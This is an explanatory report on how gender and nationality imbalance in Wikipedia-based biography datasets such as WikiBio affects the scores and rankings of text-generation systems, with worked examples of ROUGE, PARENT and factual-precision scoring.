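# Gender and nationality balance in biography datasets used to evaluate text generation

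## Biographies as a test of text generation

Researchers use biography generation to test programs that write text. The program gets some facts about a person, or only the person's name, and writes a short account of that person's life. A human or automatic grader then compares the account with Wikipedia or another source. The result is an average over all the people written about, so it depends partly on who they are.

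The facts often come as an infobox, the table at the top of many Wikipedia biographies. Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019), in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, print the infobox of the drummer Michael Dahlquist, which in shortened form runs:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Birth name | Michael Dahlquist |
| Born | December 22, 1965, Seattle, Washington |
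| Died | July 14, 2005 (aged 39), Skokie, Illinois |
| Occupation | Drummer |
| Instruments | Drums |

A program given this table should produce something close to the first sentence of the Wikipedia article, which gives Dahlquist's name, the two dates in brackets, and the statement that Dahlquist "was a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm". The sentence mostly matches the table, but it leaves out both places and includes the band's name, which no program could work out from the table.

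### Why researchers chose biographies

Lebret, Grangier and Auli (2016), in *Neural Text Generation from Structured Data with Application to the Biography Domain*, wanted a task with more varied sentences than the existing ones. Earlier datasets, such as one of weather reports, held a few tens of thousands of records at most, and each used only about 350 different words. Wikipedia had hundreds of thousands of biographies with an infobox attached, and together they used more than 400,000 different words. The infobox could serve as the program's input, and the opening of the article as the reference text with which a grader compares the output.

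Facts about a life are also fairly easy to check. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) uses biographies because they consist mostly of specific, objective statements, such as a date of birth, a profession or a prize, and because Wikipedia covers people reasonably well and seldom contradicts itself. Lebret and colleagues, however, found an article whose infobox and first sentence gave different birth months, perhaps because an editor had corrected only one.

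Min and colleagues also chose biographies for their breadth, since people differ in nationality, profession and how much has been written about them. This is a good argument for using biographies in general, but whether it holds for a particular test depends on which people its builder included.

### Writing from an infobox

In the older form of the task, which researchers call structure-to-text generation, the system turns an infobox into running prose. The standard dataset for biographies is WikiBio, which Lebret and colleagues built from the September 2015 copy of English Wikipedia. They included all 728,321 articles that had an infobox and were listed by WikiProject Biography, a group of volunteer editors, and did not select people for balance.

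They then split the articles at random, with 80% for training systems, 10% for validation (checking a system while still adjusting it) and 10% for final testing. The catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists 582,659 biographies for training, 72,831 for validation and 72,831 for testing. A random split gives the test set nearly the same mix of people as the training set. A system that has learned to write well about the most common kinds of people will therefore be tested mostly on those kinds of people.

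Lebret, Grangier and Auli explain the format in *wikipedia biography dataset*, the notes that accompany the files. Each infobox becomes a list of fields in which every word carries its position, so the name of Michael III, a pope of Alexandria, starts with "name_1:michael name_2:iii". The average infobox has about 20 fields and 53 words. The average first sentence has 26 words, of which only nine or ten also occur in the infobox. A standard infobox has a field for nationality but none for gender, so a system has to infer pronouns from the name and the other fields.

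Two versions of the task go by the name WikiBio, and their scores are not comparable because they require systems to write different amounts of text. Lebret and colleagues used only the first sentence of the biography, as did *Table-to-Text* (2018). *SynthBio* (Yuan, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2021) used the longer opening passage, which averages 97.7 words.

Biographies are still used to test text generation. *LongWeave* (2025) includes a task in which one model writes a biography from a set of structured facts and a second model checks whether each fact appears in the text.

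### Writing from a name

In the newer form, the system gets only a name. Min and colleagues gave each language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing) the prompt "Tell me a bio of", followed by the name. They drew 183 people from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, and later another 500 for larger automatic runs.

Without an infobox, a model has to draw on what it retained of its training text, or on a web search if it can run one. Some testers measure these two abilities separately. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on that model, testers ran Min and colleagues' biography prompts with and without web browsing.

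When the model is given an infobox, an obscure mountaineer should in principle be no harder to write about than a film star, since the table supplies the facts for both. With only a name, the model depends on how much text about the person exists and how much of it the model has learned or can find. So if people have written less about women, or about citizens of some countries, the effect should be clearest in the name-only form of the task.

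Yuan and colleagues gave a large language model the names of real people from WikiBio, without their infoboxes, and it produced some accurate details about them. A good score on WikiBio may therefore come partly from memory, even though the test supplies an infobox. This is one reason they built SynthBio, a test set of fictional people.

Different tests also reuse the same lists of people, along with any skew in them. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), a study of how to detect invented statements, used GPT-3 to write 238 passages, mostly about people in WikiBio. According to *SelfCheck-Eval* (2025), these came from the longest fifth of the entries in WikiBio's test set, so they were selected by length on top of whatever selection WikiBio already had. Two other papers reuse Min and colleagues' 183 names. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) tests a model on them after training it on 500 other people from the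 same task, and *Beyond Precision* (2026) uses them as one of its three benchmarks.

### Scoring the output

Suppose a system reads Dahlquist's infobox and writes, "Michael Dahlquist was a drummer. He was born in Oregon." The second sentence is wrong because the infobox lists Washington. How much this error lowers the system's score depends heavily on the measure.

ROUGE is a family of measures that count word overlap with the reference text. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-4, which Lebret and colleagues used, counts runs of four. ROUGE-L, which Yuan and colleagues used, finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. Without its dates, the reference text for Dahlquist has ten words: "Michael Dahlquist was a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm". The output also has ten. Six of them match (Michael, Dahlquist, was, a, drummer, in), and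 the second "was" doesn't count because the reference has only one. Precision, the share of the output's words that match, and recall, the share of the reference's words that match, are both 6/10, so their harmonic mean, the F-score, is 0.60. ROUGE-L also gives 0.60 because the six words appear in the same order in both texts.

Changing Oregon to Washington makes the output true but leaves its ROUGE score at 0.60, because neither word occurs in the reference text. Lebret and colleagues had noticed a similar weakness in their model's training, which treated a wrong nationality as no worse than a wrong "the" or "a". They ended their paper by calling for a way to evaluate factual accuracy.

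Dhingra and colleagues designed PARENT (Precision And Recall of Entailed N-grams from the Table) for reference texts that do not match their tables. Such texts are common, and the researchers found that 62% of the references in WikiBio contain information missing from the infobox. Under PARENT, a word in the output counts as correct if it matches the reference or if the table supports it. In the simplest version, the table supports any word that occurs in it, including in field names. Seven of the ten words in the example now count as correct, the six from before plus "born". With Washington in place of Oregon, eight do, so precision rises from 0.70 to 0.80.

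Recall under PARENT has two parts:

- **Recall against the reference** counts only the words that the table supports, so a system loses nothing for failing to guess "Silkworm". Four words of the reference are in the table (Michael, Dahlquist, drummer, Seattle) and the output has three of them, which gives 0.75.
- **Recall against the table** takes each row in turn, finds the share of its words that the output repeats in order, and averages over the rows. The name and occupation rows score 1 and the other three score 0, which gives 2/5, or 0.40. With Washington, one of the five words in the "Born" row appears and the average rises to 0.44.

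A weighted geometric mean combines the two. With equal weights, this is the square root of their product, or 0.55 for the false version and 0.57 for the true one. (Dhingra and colleagues' rule for setting the weights gave the table an average weight of 0.6 in WikiBio.) The F-score of precision and recall is then 0.61 with Oregon and 0.67 with Washington. The full measure applies the same method but also uses runs of two, three and four words, so its values would differ.

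Dhingra and colleagues give a more striking case, also about Dahlquist. One candidate sentence wrongly places the drummer in the Grateful Dead, and another correctly gives Seattle, Washington, as the place of origin. ROUGE ranks the false sentence higher (0.77 against 0.70), while PARENT ranks the true one higher (0.84 against 0.76).

Neither measure suits the name-only form very well. There is no input table, and a good biography may share few words with Wikipedia's. Graders there use factual precision, the share of the separate claims in a text that a chosen source supports. For one biography it is

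factual precision = supported claims ÷ all claims

and the score of a model is the mean of this fraction over the people the model answers about. FActScore, the measure that Min and colleagues introduced, is the best-known version. The example output contains two claims, that Dahlquist was a drummer and that Dahlquist was born in Oregon. The source supports one of them, so the factual precision is 0.50. With Washington it is 1.00.

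| Measure | "born in Oregon" (false) | "born in Washington" (true) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| PARENT, single words only | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Factual precision | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Min and colleagues first paid freelancers about $4 per biography to do the checking. Some freelancers divided each text into claims, starting from a list drafted by a language model, and others marked each claim as supported by English Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant. In the automatic version, a language model lists the claims, a search program fetches passages from Wikipedia, and a model judges whether each claim is true. OpenAI's grading model looks up the claims on the web instead, and *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) checks biographies both ways. The choice of source matters because a true claim can be marked as unsupported if the source doesn't cover it.

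A model's score is the average, over the people it writes about, of the share of its claims that are supported. Each person has the same weight, however long the biography, and anyone the model declines to write about is left out. Suppose a model makes two claims about Dahlquist, one of them supported, and ten about a second person, nine of them supported, and declines to write about a third. Its score is the mean of 0.50 and 0.90, which is 0.70. If it had written about the third person and got everything wrong, its score would have been 0.47.

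Declining to answer is called abstention, and it can raise a score. A very short answer can too. The single sentence "Michael Dahlquist was a drummer" has a factual precision of 1.00. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the abstention rate and the average number of claims alongside the score. Their software also lowers the score of any text with fewer than ten claims unless the user changes the setting, according to a copy of its instructions on Ecosyste.ms. *Beyond Precision* also measures recall, which is how many of the facts that belong in the biography the model included.

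### Who is in the average

Whichever measure a tester chooses, the main result is usually a single score for the whole set of people, and each group affects that score roughly in proportion to its size. Yuan and colleagues point out that WikiBio is heavily skewed towards North American men. If a system wrote poor biographies of African women, for example, its score would barely drop, because the test contains so few of them. It could end up with the same score as a system that writes equally well about everyone.

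A higher score on such a test is evidence that a system writes more accurately about the real people in it. But when most of those people are men from a few countries, developers and others who use the test also need to know how well the score predicts the system's accuracy on users' questions about people in general.

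## Counting who is in Wikipedia's biographies and in WikiBio

Finding out who is in a test set is mostly a matter of labelling, because infoboxes have no field for gender and because nationality can mean several things. A reasonable audit goes like this:

1. Take the people who determine the score, which for WikiBio means the test split.
2. Label each person's gender and nationality by a fixed rule, and allow "unknown" as an answer.
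3. Check a few hundred labels by hand, counting the errors separately for each group.
4. Report the unknowns in their own row, and work out how far the shares would move if all of them belonged to one group.
5. Cross the labels with each other and with occupation and decade of birth, since two sets with the same share of women can contain very different women.

### Labelling gender

The easiest method is to count pronouns. A program counts "he", "she" and "they", with their other forms, and labels the text by whichever has the majority. Yuan and colleagues did this for WikiBio. For English Wikipedia, *Women Through the Glass Ceiling* (Wagner, Graells-Garrido and colleagues, 2016) used similar labels that other researchers had derived from gendered words such as "he" and "her".

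The method needs only the text, but it fails when the text is too short to include a pronoun, as in Dahlquist's opening sentence. It also goes wrong when a biography dwells on somebody else. "She married a general, who wrote his memoirs after he lost his sight" has one feminine pronoun and three masculine ones, so the program would label its subject a man. This mistake probably affects women more often, since Wagner and colleagues found that words about family and relationships were more prominent in women's biographies. Pronoun counts can also be harder to interpret in other languages. In *Developing a Multilingual Corpus of Wikipedia Biographies*, Devinney, Eklund and colleagues (2023) warn that grammatical gender may account for part of the masculine majority they found in Russian.

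A second method is to look the person up in Wikidata, where volunteers record gender as a separate entry. These entries are very accurate where they exist. Huq and Ciampaglia (2024), in *Survival of the Notable*, checked 500 random biographies by hand and found no wrong gender, so a true error rate much above 0.6% is unlikely. Coverage is weaker, because writing a Wikipedia article doesn't automatically create a Wikidata item. A person or a bot has to add the item and fill in the gender (*WikiProject Women in Red/Metrics/Wikidata*). Huq and Ciampaglia could not match 52,047 of about 2.02 million biographies (2.6%). They also left out people whose recorded gender was neither man nor woman, because these made up only 0.09% of the data.

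The third method, guessing gender from first names, is for data that contain little else, as is often the case in studies of authorship. *The gender gap in science* (Holman, Stuart-Fox and Hauser, 2018) estimated the gender of 36 million authors from more than 100 countries. Names such as Andrea and Jean belong mostly to men in one country and mostly to women in another, and Chinese names lose much of their information about gender when written in Latin letters. The error rate therefore varies with nationality, which complicates an audit of gender balance by nationality.

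Even a small, even error rate inflates the share of a minority. Suppose a fraction *p* of the people are women and the method mislabels a fraction *e* of each gender. The measured share is then

*m* = *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*

If 16% of the biographies are about women and the error rate *e* is 5% for both women and men, the share labelled as women, *m*, is 0.152 + 0.042, or 19.4%. More than a fifth of the people labelled as women are then men. An auditor who has measured *e* by hand can recover the true share as (*m* − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*).

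People whose gender a method cannot identify may differ from the rest, so dropping them could skew the results. *Biographical articles in scientific literature*, an analysis of biographical articles in scholarly journals, reports a mean of 0.24 citations for articles whose subject's gender the algorithm could not identify, against 0.21 for articles about men and 0.19 for those about women.

For real people, Wikidata is the best first source for gender, with pronouns as a check and as a fallback for anyone without an entry. Where the two disagree, somebody should read the article.

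### Labelling nationality

Nationality is harder to count because the possible rules for assigning it measure different things. The singer Freddie Mercury, for example, was born in Zanzibar, now part of Tanzania, and became famous as a British musician. An audit would place him in Africa if it used birthplace, but in Europe if it used citizenship or stated nationality.

Birthplace is the easiest to process because a geocoding program can turn a place name into a country, though the program must handle old place names and moved borders. Birthplace also gives the wrong country for migrants and for children born while their parents were living abroad. Citizenship is closer to the usual meaning of nationality, but one person can have several citizenships, including those of states that no longer exist. A person born in Tbilisi in 1950 might be listed as Soviet, Georgian or both. An auditor who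 counts every Soviet citizen as Russian will miscount Georgians and Kazakhs.

Readers see the stated nationality, such as "American" in "an American drummer", and a system is likely to write it. But it depends on an editor's choice of words and may be a term like "Scottish" or "Kurdish" that does not correspond to a state. Using category labels to count nationality is also risky. Field, Park and colleagues (2021) mention in *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios* that the article on Steve Jobs is in the category "American people of German descent", so a careless keyword search would count him as German.

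Citizenship is a sensible main label for most tests, with former states mapped to present ones by place of birth. People with two citizenships can count as half in each country, which keeps the total at 100%. Labelling everyone by birthplace as well and reporting how many people fall in a different continent under that rule is also useful.

### The WikiBio test set

Yuan and colleagues counted pronouns in every text of the WikiBio test set:

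| Majority pronoun | Share of texts | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| he | 59% | 43,000 |
| she | 12% | 8,700 |
| they | 2% | 1,500 |
| no majority | 27% | 19,700 |

A majority pronoun can be found in 73% of the texts. It is "she" in 12% of all texts, so women are about 16% of the texts that can be classified, or 17% if those with a majority of "they" are left out. There are so many texts that chance hardly affects these figures, but the unclassified 27% could. Women would be 12% of the set if all the unclassified texts were about men, and 39% if all were about women.

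Women's true share of the biographies in WikiBio is probably near 16%. WikiProject Women in Red, a group of volunteers who write missing biographies of women, gives a share of 15.84% for English Wikipedia at the end of September 2015, the month of the Wikipedia copy used to build WikiBio. That count relies on Wikidata, so it avoids the weaknesses of counting pronouns. It is only rough evidence for WikiBio, because WikiBio includes only articles with infoboxes and the volunteers suspect that their early counts were incomplete.

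Yuan and colleagues label the "they" texts as non-binary, but most of them are probably not about non-binary people. If WikiBio had the same 0.09% of other genders that Huq and Ciampaglia found in Wikidata, the test set would contain about 65 such people, compared with some 1,500 "they" texts. Bands are one likely source of these texts, since musical artists make up 11.7% of WikiBio and Wikipedia uses the same infobox for groups as for solo performers. A short text can also get a "they" majority from a sentence about a couple and their children. Devinney and colleagues looked for non-binary pronouns in several languages and found them extremely rare where these could be distinguished from plural or neutral uses. An audit should therefore report these texts as "they" and take the number of non-binary people from Wikidata.

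For nationality, Yuan and colleagues used a geocoding service to sort the birthplaces listed in infoboxes by continent. They could not place 23% of the infoboxes because the birthplace field was missing or the service failed to read it. Their chart compares each continent's share of biographies with its share of world population, and they write that most biographies on English Wikipedia are about Americans and Europeans. North America and Europe have about a sixth of the world's people, and Asia and Africa have roughly three-quarters.

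The missing birthplaces cannot explain a skew of that size. If half of the 77% of people with a known birthplace came from North America and Europe, these continents would still account for at least 38% of the whole set, even if everyone with a missing birthplace came from elsewhere. Missing birthplaces matter far more for small groups. A continent with 4% of the known birthplaces could have anywhere from 3% to 26% of the whole set, so the auditor should look up a sample of the infoboxes without a birthplace by hand.

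WikiBio is also uneven by occupation. Scientists make up 4.4% of it and writers 3.6%, while spies and theologians make up 0.03% each and mountaineers 0.009%. These figures are shares of infobox types, so they understate some professions. For example, the "sportsperson" infobox accounts for 9%, but this leaves out the many athletes who have an infobox specific to their sport.

### Wikipedia as a whole

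Wikipedia has changed since 2015. These are the main counts for the English edition:

| Date of data | Biographies counted | Women | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 893,380 | 15.5% | Wagner and colleagues |
| September 2015 | 1,299,047 | 15.84% | Women in Red |
| Late 2019 | 1,383,430 | 16.58% | Bolón Brun and Gullón Altés |
| December 2019 | 1,678,323 | 18.18% | Women in Red |
| November 2023 | 1,975,779 | 19.8% | Huq and Ciampaglia |
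| December 2024 | 2,040,570 | 20.00% | Women in Red |
| December 2025 | 2,107,089 | 20.27% | Women in Red |
| June 2026 | 2,135,812 | 20.38% | Women in Red |

The two counts from 2019 come from the same few months and both depend on Wikidata's gender entries, yet they differ by 1.6 percentage points. *Wikigender* (Bolón Brun and Gullón Altés, 2022) covered about 300,000 fewer biographies, so the difference probably comes from which articles each count included. A difference of about a point between two studies is therefore weak evidence of a trend. The yearly series from Women in Red is more reliable for judging trends, and it rises every year. News reports still sometimes give lower figures. *Sandi Toksvig backs Cambridge-linked project to address Wikipedia’s gender gap* (bdnews24, October 2026) quoted a Wikimedia Foundation estimate of 19%.

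Women in Red began in July 2015, and its members had logged about 255,000 new articles by the end of 2025. Women were the subjects of 28.3% of the net increase in biographies in 2025, but their share of all biographies rose by only a quarter of a percentage point because there were already so many biographies. At the 2025 pace, that share would take about 47 years to reach 25% and could never pass 28.3%. A test set drawn only from recently created articles should therefore have a higher share of women than one drawn from all articles.

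Among the 20 largest language editions in the 2014 data, Wagner and colleagues found that the share of women ranged from 13.2% in German to 22.6% in Korean. They took gender from pronouns and similar words for English and from Wikidata for the other languages, so small differences between English and the rest may come from this difference in method.

Sport has a large effect on the English figure. Women in Red publish an analysis from August 2023 in which Andrew Gray counted biographies of living people by decade of birth, with and without athletes:

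| Born in | Women, all living people | Women, without athletes |
|---|---|---|
| 1930s | 18.1% | 21.2% |
| 1950s | 21.1% | 24.7% |
| 1970s | 25.2% | 33.7% |
| 1980s | 25.1% | 42.7% |
| 1990s | 24.5% | 50.5% |

Athletes account for about 85% of the living people born in the 1990s who have Wikipedia biographies, and about four in five of those athletes are men. A random sample of young people from Wikipedia is therefore mostly male athletes. Outside sport, half of the people in this generation are women. This balance may not last as the generation ages, because people who become well known before 35 tend to be performers, while politicians and professors tend to become well known later.

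### The evidence on nationality

Researchers have counted nationality on Wikipedia much less carefully than gender. Devinney and colleagues extracted biographies in English, Swedish, Russian and Chinese and ran a topic model, a program that groups words that often occur together, on 50,000 articles from each language. In all four samples, the people were concentrated in regions where the language is mainly spoken. Topics about foreign history mainly covered Europe in the English, Swedish and Russian samples, while the Chinese sample had more about East Asia. Field and colleagues describe earlier work with a similar result: each Wikipedia edition favoured people from countries that speak its language. Adding languages to a test would therefore bring in people from more countries, but each language would have its own skew.

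In 2013, Wikipedia had more coverage of Germany than of Africa and South America combined, according to an Oxford Internet Institute study that the bdnews24 article cites via *The Guardian*. The study is too old and too broad to give a figure for biographies today.

Women from outside Europe and North America seem to be missing more often than the separate gender and regional skews would predict. Devinney and colleagues cite an analysis of writers' biographies on English Wikipedia, by Stranisci and others, as evidence that women of non-Western background are particularly under-represented. Suppose 5% of the people in a test dataset are African and 16% are women. If the two were independent, African women would be 0.8% of the dataset, which is about 580 people in WikiBio's test split but only one or two in a list of 183 names. This additional under-representation would make the real numbers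 lower.

Extraction can make the imbalance worse. Devinney and colleagues note that a program written for one Wikipedia edition often misses less well-documented people when used unchanged on another. Their own English corpus, which requires biographies to have at least 1,000 characters, contains 1.2 million biographies from a time when Wikipedia had over 1.9 million. Anyone who filters a test set for long articles or full infoboxes should repeat the audit afterward.

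### Why there are fewer women

History explains a good part of the gap. Wagner and colleagues found that women were 7.8% of biography subjects born before 1900 and 16.8% of those born later. Universities, parliaments and armies excluded women for most of the period that an encyclopedia covers, so The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, asked whether an equal share is possible. Women's share also rises by decade of birth in Gray's table, which fits this explanation. History explains less of the gap in sport, where editors add to the imbalance by treating so many professional players as worth an article.

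Wikipedia's notability rule reproduces past gender imbalances in published coverage. To qualify for an article, a person must have been covered in some depth by several reliable, independent publications, and women have received less of this coverage. *Biographical articles in scientific literature* reports that over 90% of biographical articles in scholarly journals around 1945 were about men, and that the share about women levelled off at around 20% from the 1970s. This is close to the present share on Wikipedia. Separately, limited sources may also affect what a model can write about a person.

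Editors may apply the rule unevenly. In the best-known case, they rejected a draft biography of the physicist Donna Strickland before she won the Nobel Prize in 2018, although her two co-winners had been on Wikipedia since 2005. In *Ms. Categorized*, Tripodi studied more than 20,000 biographies nominated for deletion and found that women's were more likely than men's to be nominated and also more likely to be kept, which suggests that editors had often misjudged them.

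The Signpost (2021) objected that such a difference shows bias only if the analysis properly accounts for other causes. For example, newer articles tend to be shorter and attract more scrutiny, and many women's biographies are new. Huq and Ciampaglia controlled for when an article was created and whether its subject was alive or historical, and women's biographies were still nominated for deletion at a 26% higher rate. Once nominated, 45.9% of women's biographies and 52.4% of men's were deleted. The study did not control for occupation or article quality, so the objection still partly applies.

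Whatever its cause, this difference contributes little to the overall gap. Huq and Ciampaglia's data cover more than two decades, during which editors deleted 9,432 women's biographies. If editors had kept all of these and still deleted the men's, the share of women would be less than half a percentage point higher. The data leave out other routes to deletion, and they cannot include articles that people never wrote because they expected others to contest them. Still, the gap arises mainly from which articles people create.

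If editors demand more of women, the women who do get in should be better known than the men. Wagner and colleagues tested this by counting the language editions in which each person appears. After they controlled for profession and decade of birth, women appeared in 13% more editions than men. Among people born since 1900, the shortage of women was greatest at the lowest level of fame, where a person has an article in only one language. That group had 5.62 men for every woman, compared with 4.94 expected by chance. Women also attracted Google searches from more countries than men did, an average of 1.93 against 1.51, though that comparison did not control for age or profession.

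Wagner and colleagues call this a subtle glass ceiling and say its cause could lie with the editors or the sources. For people born before 1900, the relation was reversed. In earlier work, the same group found that women and men from three reference lists of notable people were equally likely to have an article. A higher bar for women is therefore plausible among recent and less famous people, but doubtful for others.

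Earlier studies of sociology, economics and physics found that male academics were roughly twice as likely as female academics to have a Wikipedia biography, according to PsyPost's *Female biology professors are now more likely to have a Wikipedia page*. Lemieux, Zhang and Tripodi, in *“Too Soon” to Count?*, found that a strong online presence predicted whether a white male academic's article would survive a deletion debate. Women and people of colour were more likely to lose their articles even when their online presence was equal or greater.

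In at least one field, the gender gap has since reversed. *Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026) reviews a study by Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar of all 5,825 tenured and tenure-track biology professors at the leading US research universities. Women were less likely than men to have a biography until 2018, but 25% more likely by 2024. The women with biographies had fewer publications and citations than the men, which suggests that men now need a stronger record to get one. In a survey of 1,839 professors in Germany, women had about 40% higher odds of having an article on German Wikipedia after the researchers controlled for other factors. This advantage was confined to science and technology.

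The biology study also gives the best evidence that it matters who edits. Editors from Women in Red or a sister project on women scientists wrote 80 of the 163 women's biographies created since 2015. A few motivated people can evidently change the balance of a small field within a decade, under the same rules and with the same sources. Wikipedia's editors as a whole remain mostly male and Western. *Wikipedia as a sociotechnical phenomenon* (Baker, Al-Qrize and Al Sawadi, 2026) examined the most active editors of 80 English and 20 Arabic articles. In 14.2% of cases the editor publicly identified as female, and in 67.9% the editor was in North America, Western Europe, Australia, New Zealand or Japan. The sample is small and many editors do not state their gender, so the figures are only indicative.

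How a test builder can fix the gender imbalance depends on its cause. Waiting for a newer copy of Wikipedia will not bring balance, because the share of biographies about women changes too slowly. Choosing a field where volunteers have added many biographies of women may bring balance, but the men and women in that field may then differ in seniority.

### How the articles differ

Biographies of men and women also differ in wording, partly because their subjects have different occupations. In Wagner and colleagues' data, the words most typical of men born since 1900 were "played", "league" and "football", while those most typical of women were "actress", "women's" and "female". Mentioning football in an article on a footballer isn't bias, so Bolón Brun and Gullón Altés balanced the occupations before training a program to guess a person's gender from the adjectives in the opening of the article.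 Adjectives alone helped little, giving 54.6% accuracy where guessing would give 50%, but adding nouns raised it to 62.9%.

Field and colleagues went further and matched each woman's article with the most similar man's article. They measured similarity by the categories that Wikipedia's editors attach to an article, and gave rare categories more weight, since two people who share "American short story writers" have more in common than two who share "Living people". They also had to correct for the length of the category list. Without a correction, articles with many categories match everything, and dividing by the number of categories favours articles with very few. The compromise was to divide by

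(1 − *s*) × *average* + *s* × *n*

where *n* is the article's own number of categories, *average* is the mean over all articles, and *s* is a setting between 0 and 1 that the researchers tune. With an average of 10 and *s* at 0.3, an article with 30 categories has a divisor of 16, and one with 5 categories has a divisor of 8.5. Field and colleagues then discarded any pair with fewer than two categories in common.

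Several earlier studies had found that women's articles were longer on average. But when Field and colleagues matched articles about cisgender women (women who are not transgender) with articles about similar men, the women's articles tended to be shorter and to exist in fewer languages. Articles about African American women were available in more languages than those about comparable other American men, but in fewer than those about comparable other American women, so a single figure for all women would have hidden this difference.

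The finding on languages seems to contradict Wagner and colleagues, who found that women appear in more language editions than men. The later study matches people much more closely, using detailed categories and not just broad profession and decade. It also came after volunteers had spent several years adding many new women to English Wikipedia, and new articles are less likely to have been translated yet. Either could explain the change. Matching also leaves out people with no close counterpart, and it cannot detect bias in the categories themselves.

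Links between articles are skewed toward men too. Wagner and colleagues ranked people by PageRank, which gives a page a high score when other well-linked pages link to it. Women made up 16.8% of the ranked people born since 1900, but a smaller share of those at the top, at every cutoff they used. A test set of well-linked people would therefore have a smaller share of women than a random sample.

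For tests that start from an infobox, the most direct gender difference is in the infobox fields. Of the 340 infobox fields that Wagner and colleagues examined, 33 differed significantly between men and women. Fields for team, position and number of matches were more common for men because of the number of male athletes. Fields that were more common for women born since 1900 included occupation, birth name and spouse.

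## How the make-up of a test set changes scores and measured bias

The overall score on a biography test equals each group's average score times that group's share of the people, added up over the groups. For a set of men and women,

*S* = (1 − *w*) × *M* + *w* × *F*

where *M* is the average score on men, *F* is the average score on women and *w* is the share of women. Women are about 16.4% of the WikiBio test texts that have a majority pronoun. With that mix, a system that scores 80 on men and 75 on women gets 79.2 overall. On a set with equal numbers of men and women it gets 77.5.

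Raising the share of women in a test set from 16.4% to 50% changes the overall score by 0.336 times the gap between the scores for women and men. A gap of 5 points changes the overall score by about 1.7 points, and a gap of 20 points changes it by about 6.7. Smaller groups have less effect. If African women make up 0.8% of a set and a system scores 30 points lower on them than on everyone else, its overall score is about a quarter of a point lower than it would be without that gap.

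This calculation assumes that *M* and *F* stay the same when the shares change, but *F* could fall if a builder reaches 50% women by adding obscure ones. The shares also change if the score leaves out people the system declines to write about. For example, if a set is 16.4% women and a system answers for 80% of the men but only 60% of the women, women make up 12.8% of the average.

### When the ranking changes

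Many people use a test only to find out which system is better, and for them a shift of a point or two would not matter if it affected every system equally. But systems can have different gaps. These scores are invented:

| System | Men | Women | Overall, 16.4% women | Overall, 50% women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 76.7 | 70.0 |
| B | 77 | 70 | 75.9 | 73.5 |

System A scores higher than System B on the first mix and lower on the second, although neither system has changed. A leads by 3 points on biographies of men and B leads by 10 on biographies of women, so the two tie when women make up 3/(3 + 10), or 23%, of the test set. By June 2026, 20.4% of English Wikipedia's biographies were about women, so A would still lead on a new random sample of them, by 75.9 to 75.6.

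A reversal like this can happen only when each system is better on one of the groups. If B had been better on both, it would have won with any mix. A tester cannot distinguish these cases from the overall scores alone, and so needs the scores for each group.

The best evidence on how often rankings change comes from tests of other abilities. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) combined 54 existing tests, labelled every question by subject and compared 15 models. On science questions, 29.5% of the pairs of models ranked in the opposite order from their order on art and sports questions. Among pairs within 5 points of each other overall, the median gap was 1.24 points overall but 4.70 points within subjects. Biographies of men and women probably have more in common than science and sports questions do, so rankings should reverse less often between them.

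Other tests have proved more stable. *AcuityBench* (2026) measures how well models judge the urgency of a patient's condition. Giving its four levels of urgency equal weight lowered every model's accuracy but moved no model by more than three places. Removing one source of questions had a larger effect, dropping GPT-5-mini from third to eighth. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) rescored models on the questions that least favoured particular families of models. In four of five benchmarks, the overall rankings stayed stable, and the reversals beyond those expected from comparable random subsets were mostly between nearly tied models. A large lead will therefore usually remain after a change in the mix of people, but a lead of a point or less, like A's, may disappear.

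Comparing scores from different test sets can be misleading. The Korean version of MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, has 76.1% science and technology questions according to *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, while the English original leans towards the humanities and social sciences. A model could therefore score lower in Korean because of the subjects rather than the language. Biography tests could have the same problem. In 2014, women made up 13.2% of biographies in German Wikipedia and 22.6% in Korean Wikipedia. A system that scored 20 points lower on women than on men would score about 2 points lower on the Korean set of biographies, even if it handled both languages equally well.

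An even set gives a fairer average, but it does not ensure that the average describes each group well. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) removed overly similar questions from uneven benchmarks and found that models' accuracy on separate topics often moved closer to their overall accuracy. Adding women to a biography test does not have this effect if *M* and *F* stay the same. On the even set, System A's overall score is 10 points below its score for men and 10 points above its score for women.

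### How precisely a set can measure a gap

The mix also determines how precisely a tester can measure the gap itself. If individual scores have variance *σ*², the average over *k* people has variance *σ*²/*k*. A set of *n* people contains *nw* women and *n*(1 − *w*) men, and the variance of the difference between their averages is the sum of the two variances:

*σ*²/(*nw*) + *σ*²/(*n*(1 − *w*)) = *σ*²/(*n* · *w* · (1 − *w*))

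The product *w*(1 − *w*), where *w* is the share of women, is 0.25 for an even set and 0.137 for a set with 16.4% women. The uneven set therefore needs about 1.8 times as many people to measure the gap equally well.

The table below shows what this means if individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, an invented but plausible figure. The smaller sets are the same sizes as the two lists of names that Min and colleagues used, but their mixes are hypothetical.

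| Test set | Women | 95% margin of error on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 183 people, 16.4% women | 30 | ±7.8 points |
| 183 people, even | 91 or 92 | ±5.8 points |
| 500 people, 16.4% women | 82 | ±4.7 points |
| 500 people, even | 250 | ±3.5 points |
| WikiBio test set | about 8,700 | ±0.5 points |

WikiBio's test set is so large that its skew hardly affects automatic measurements of the gap between men and women, but the skew does matter when people have to check each text. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 500 biographies if half are of women, and about 915 if 16.4% are. At the $4 per biography that Min and colleagues paid, checking the uneven set would cost roughly $3,700, compared with $2,000 for the even one.

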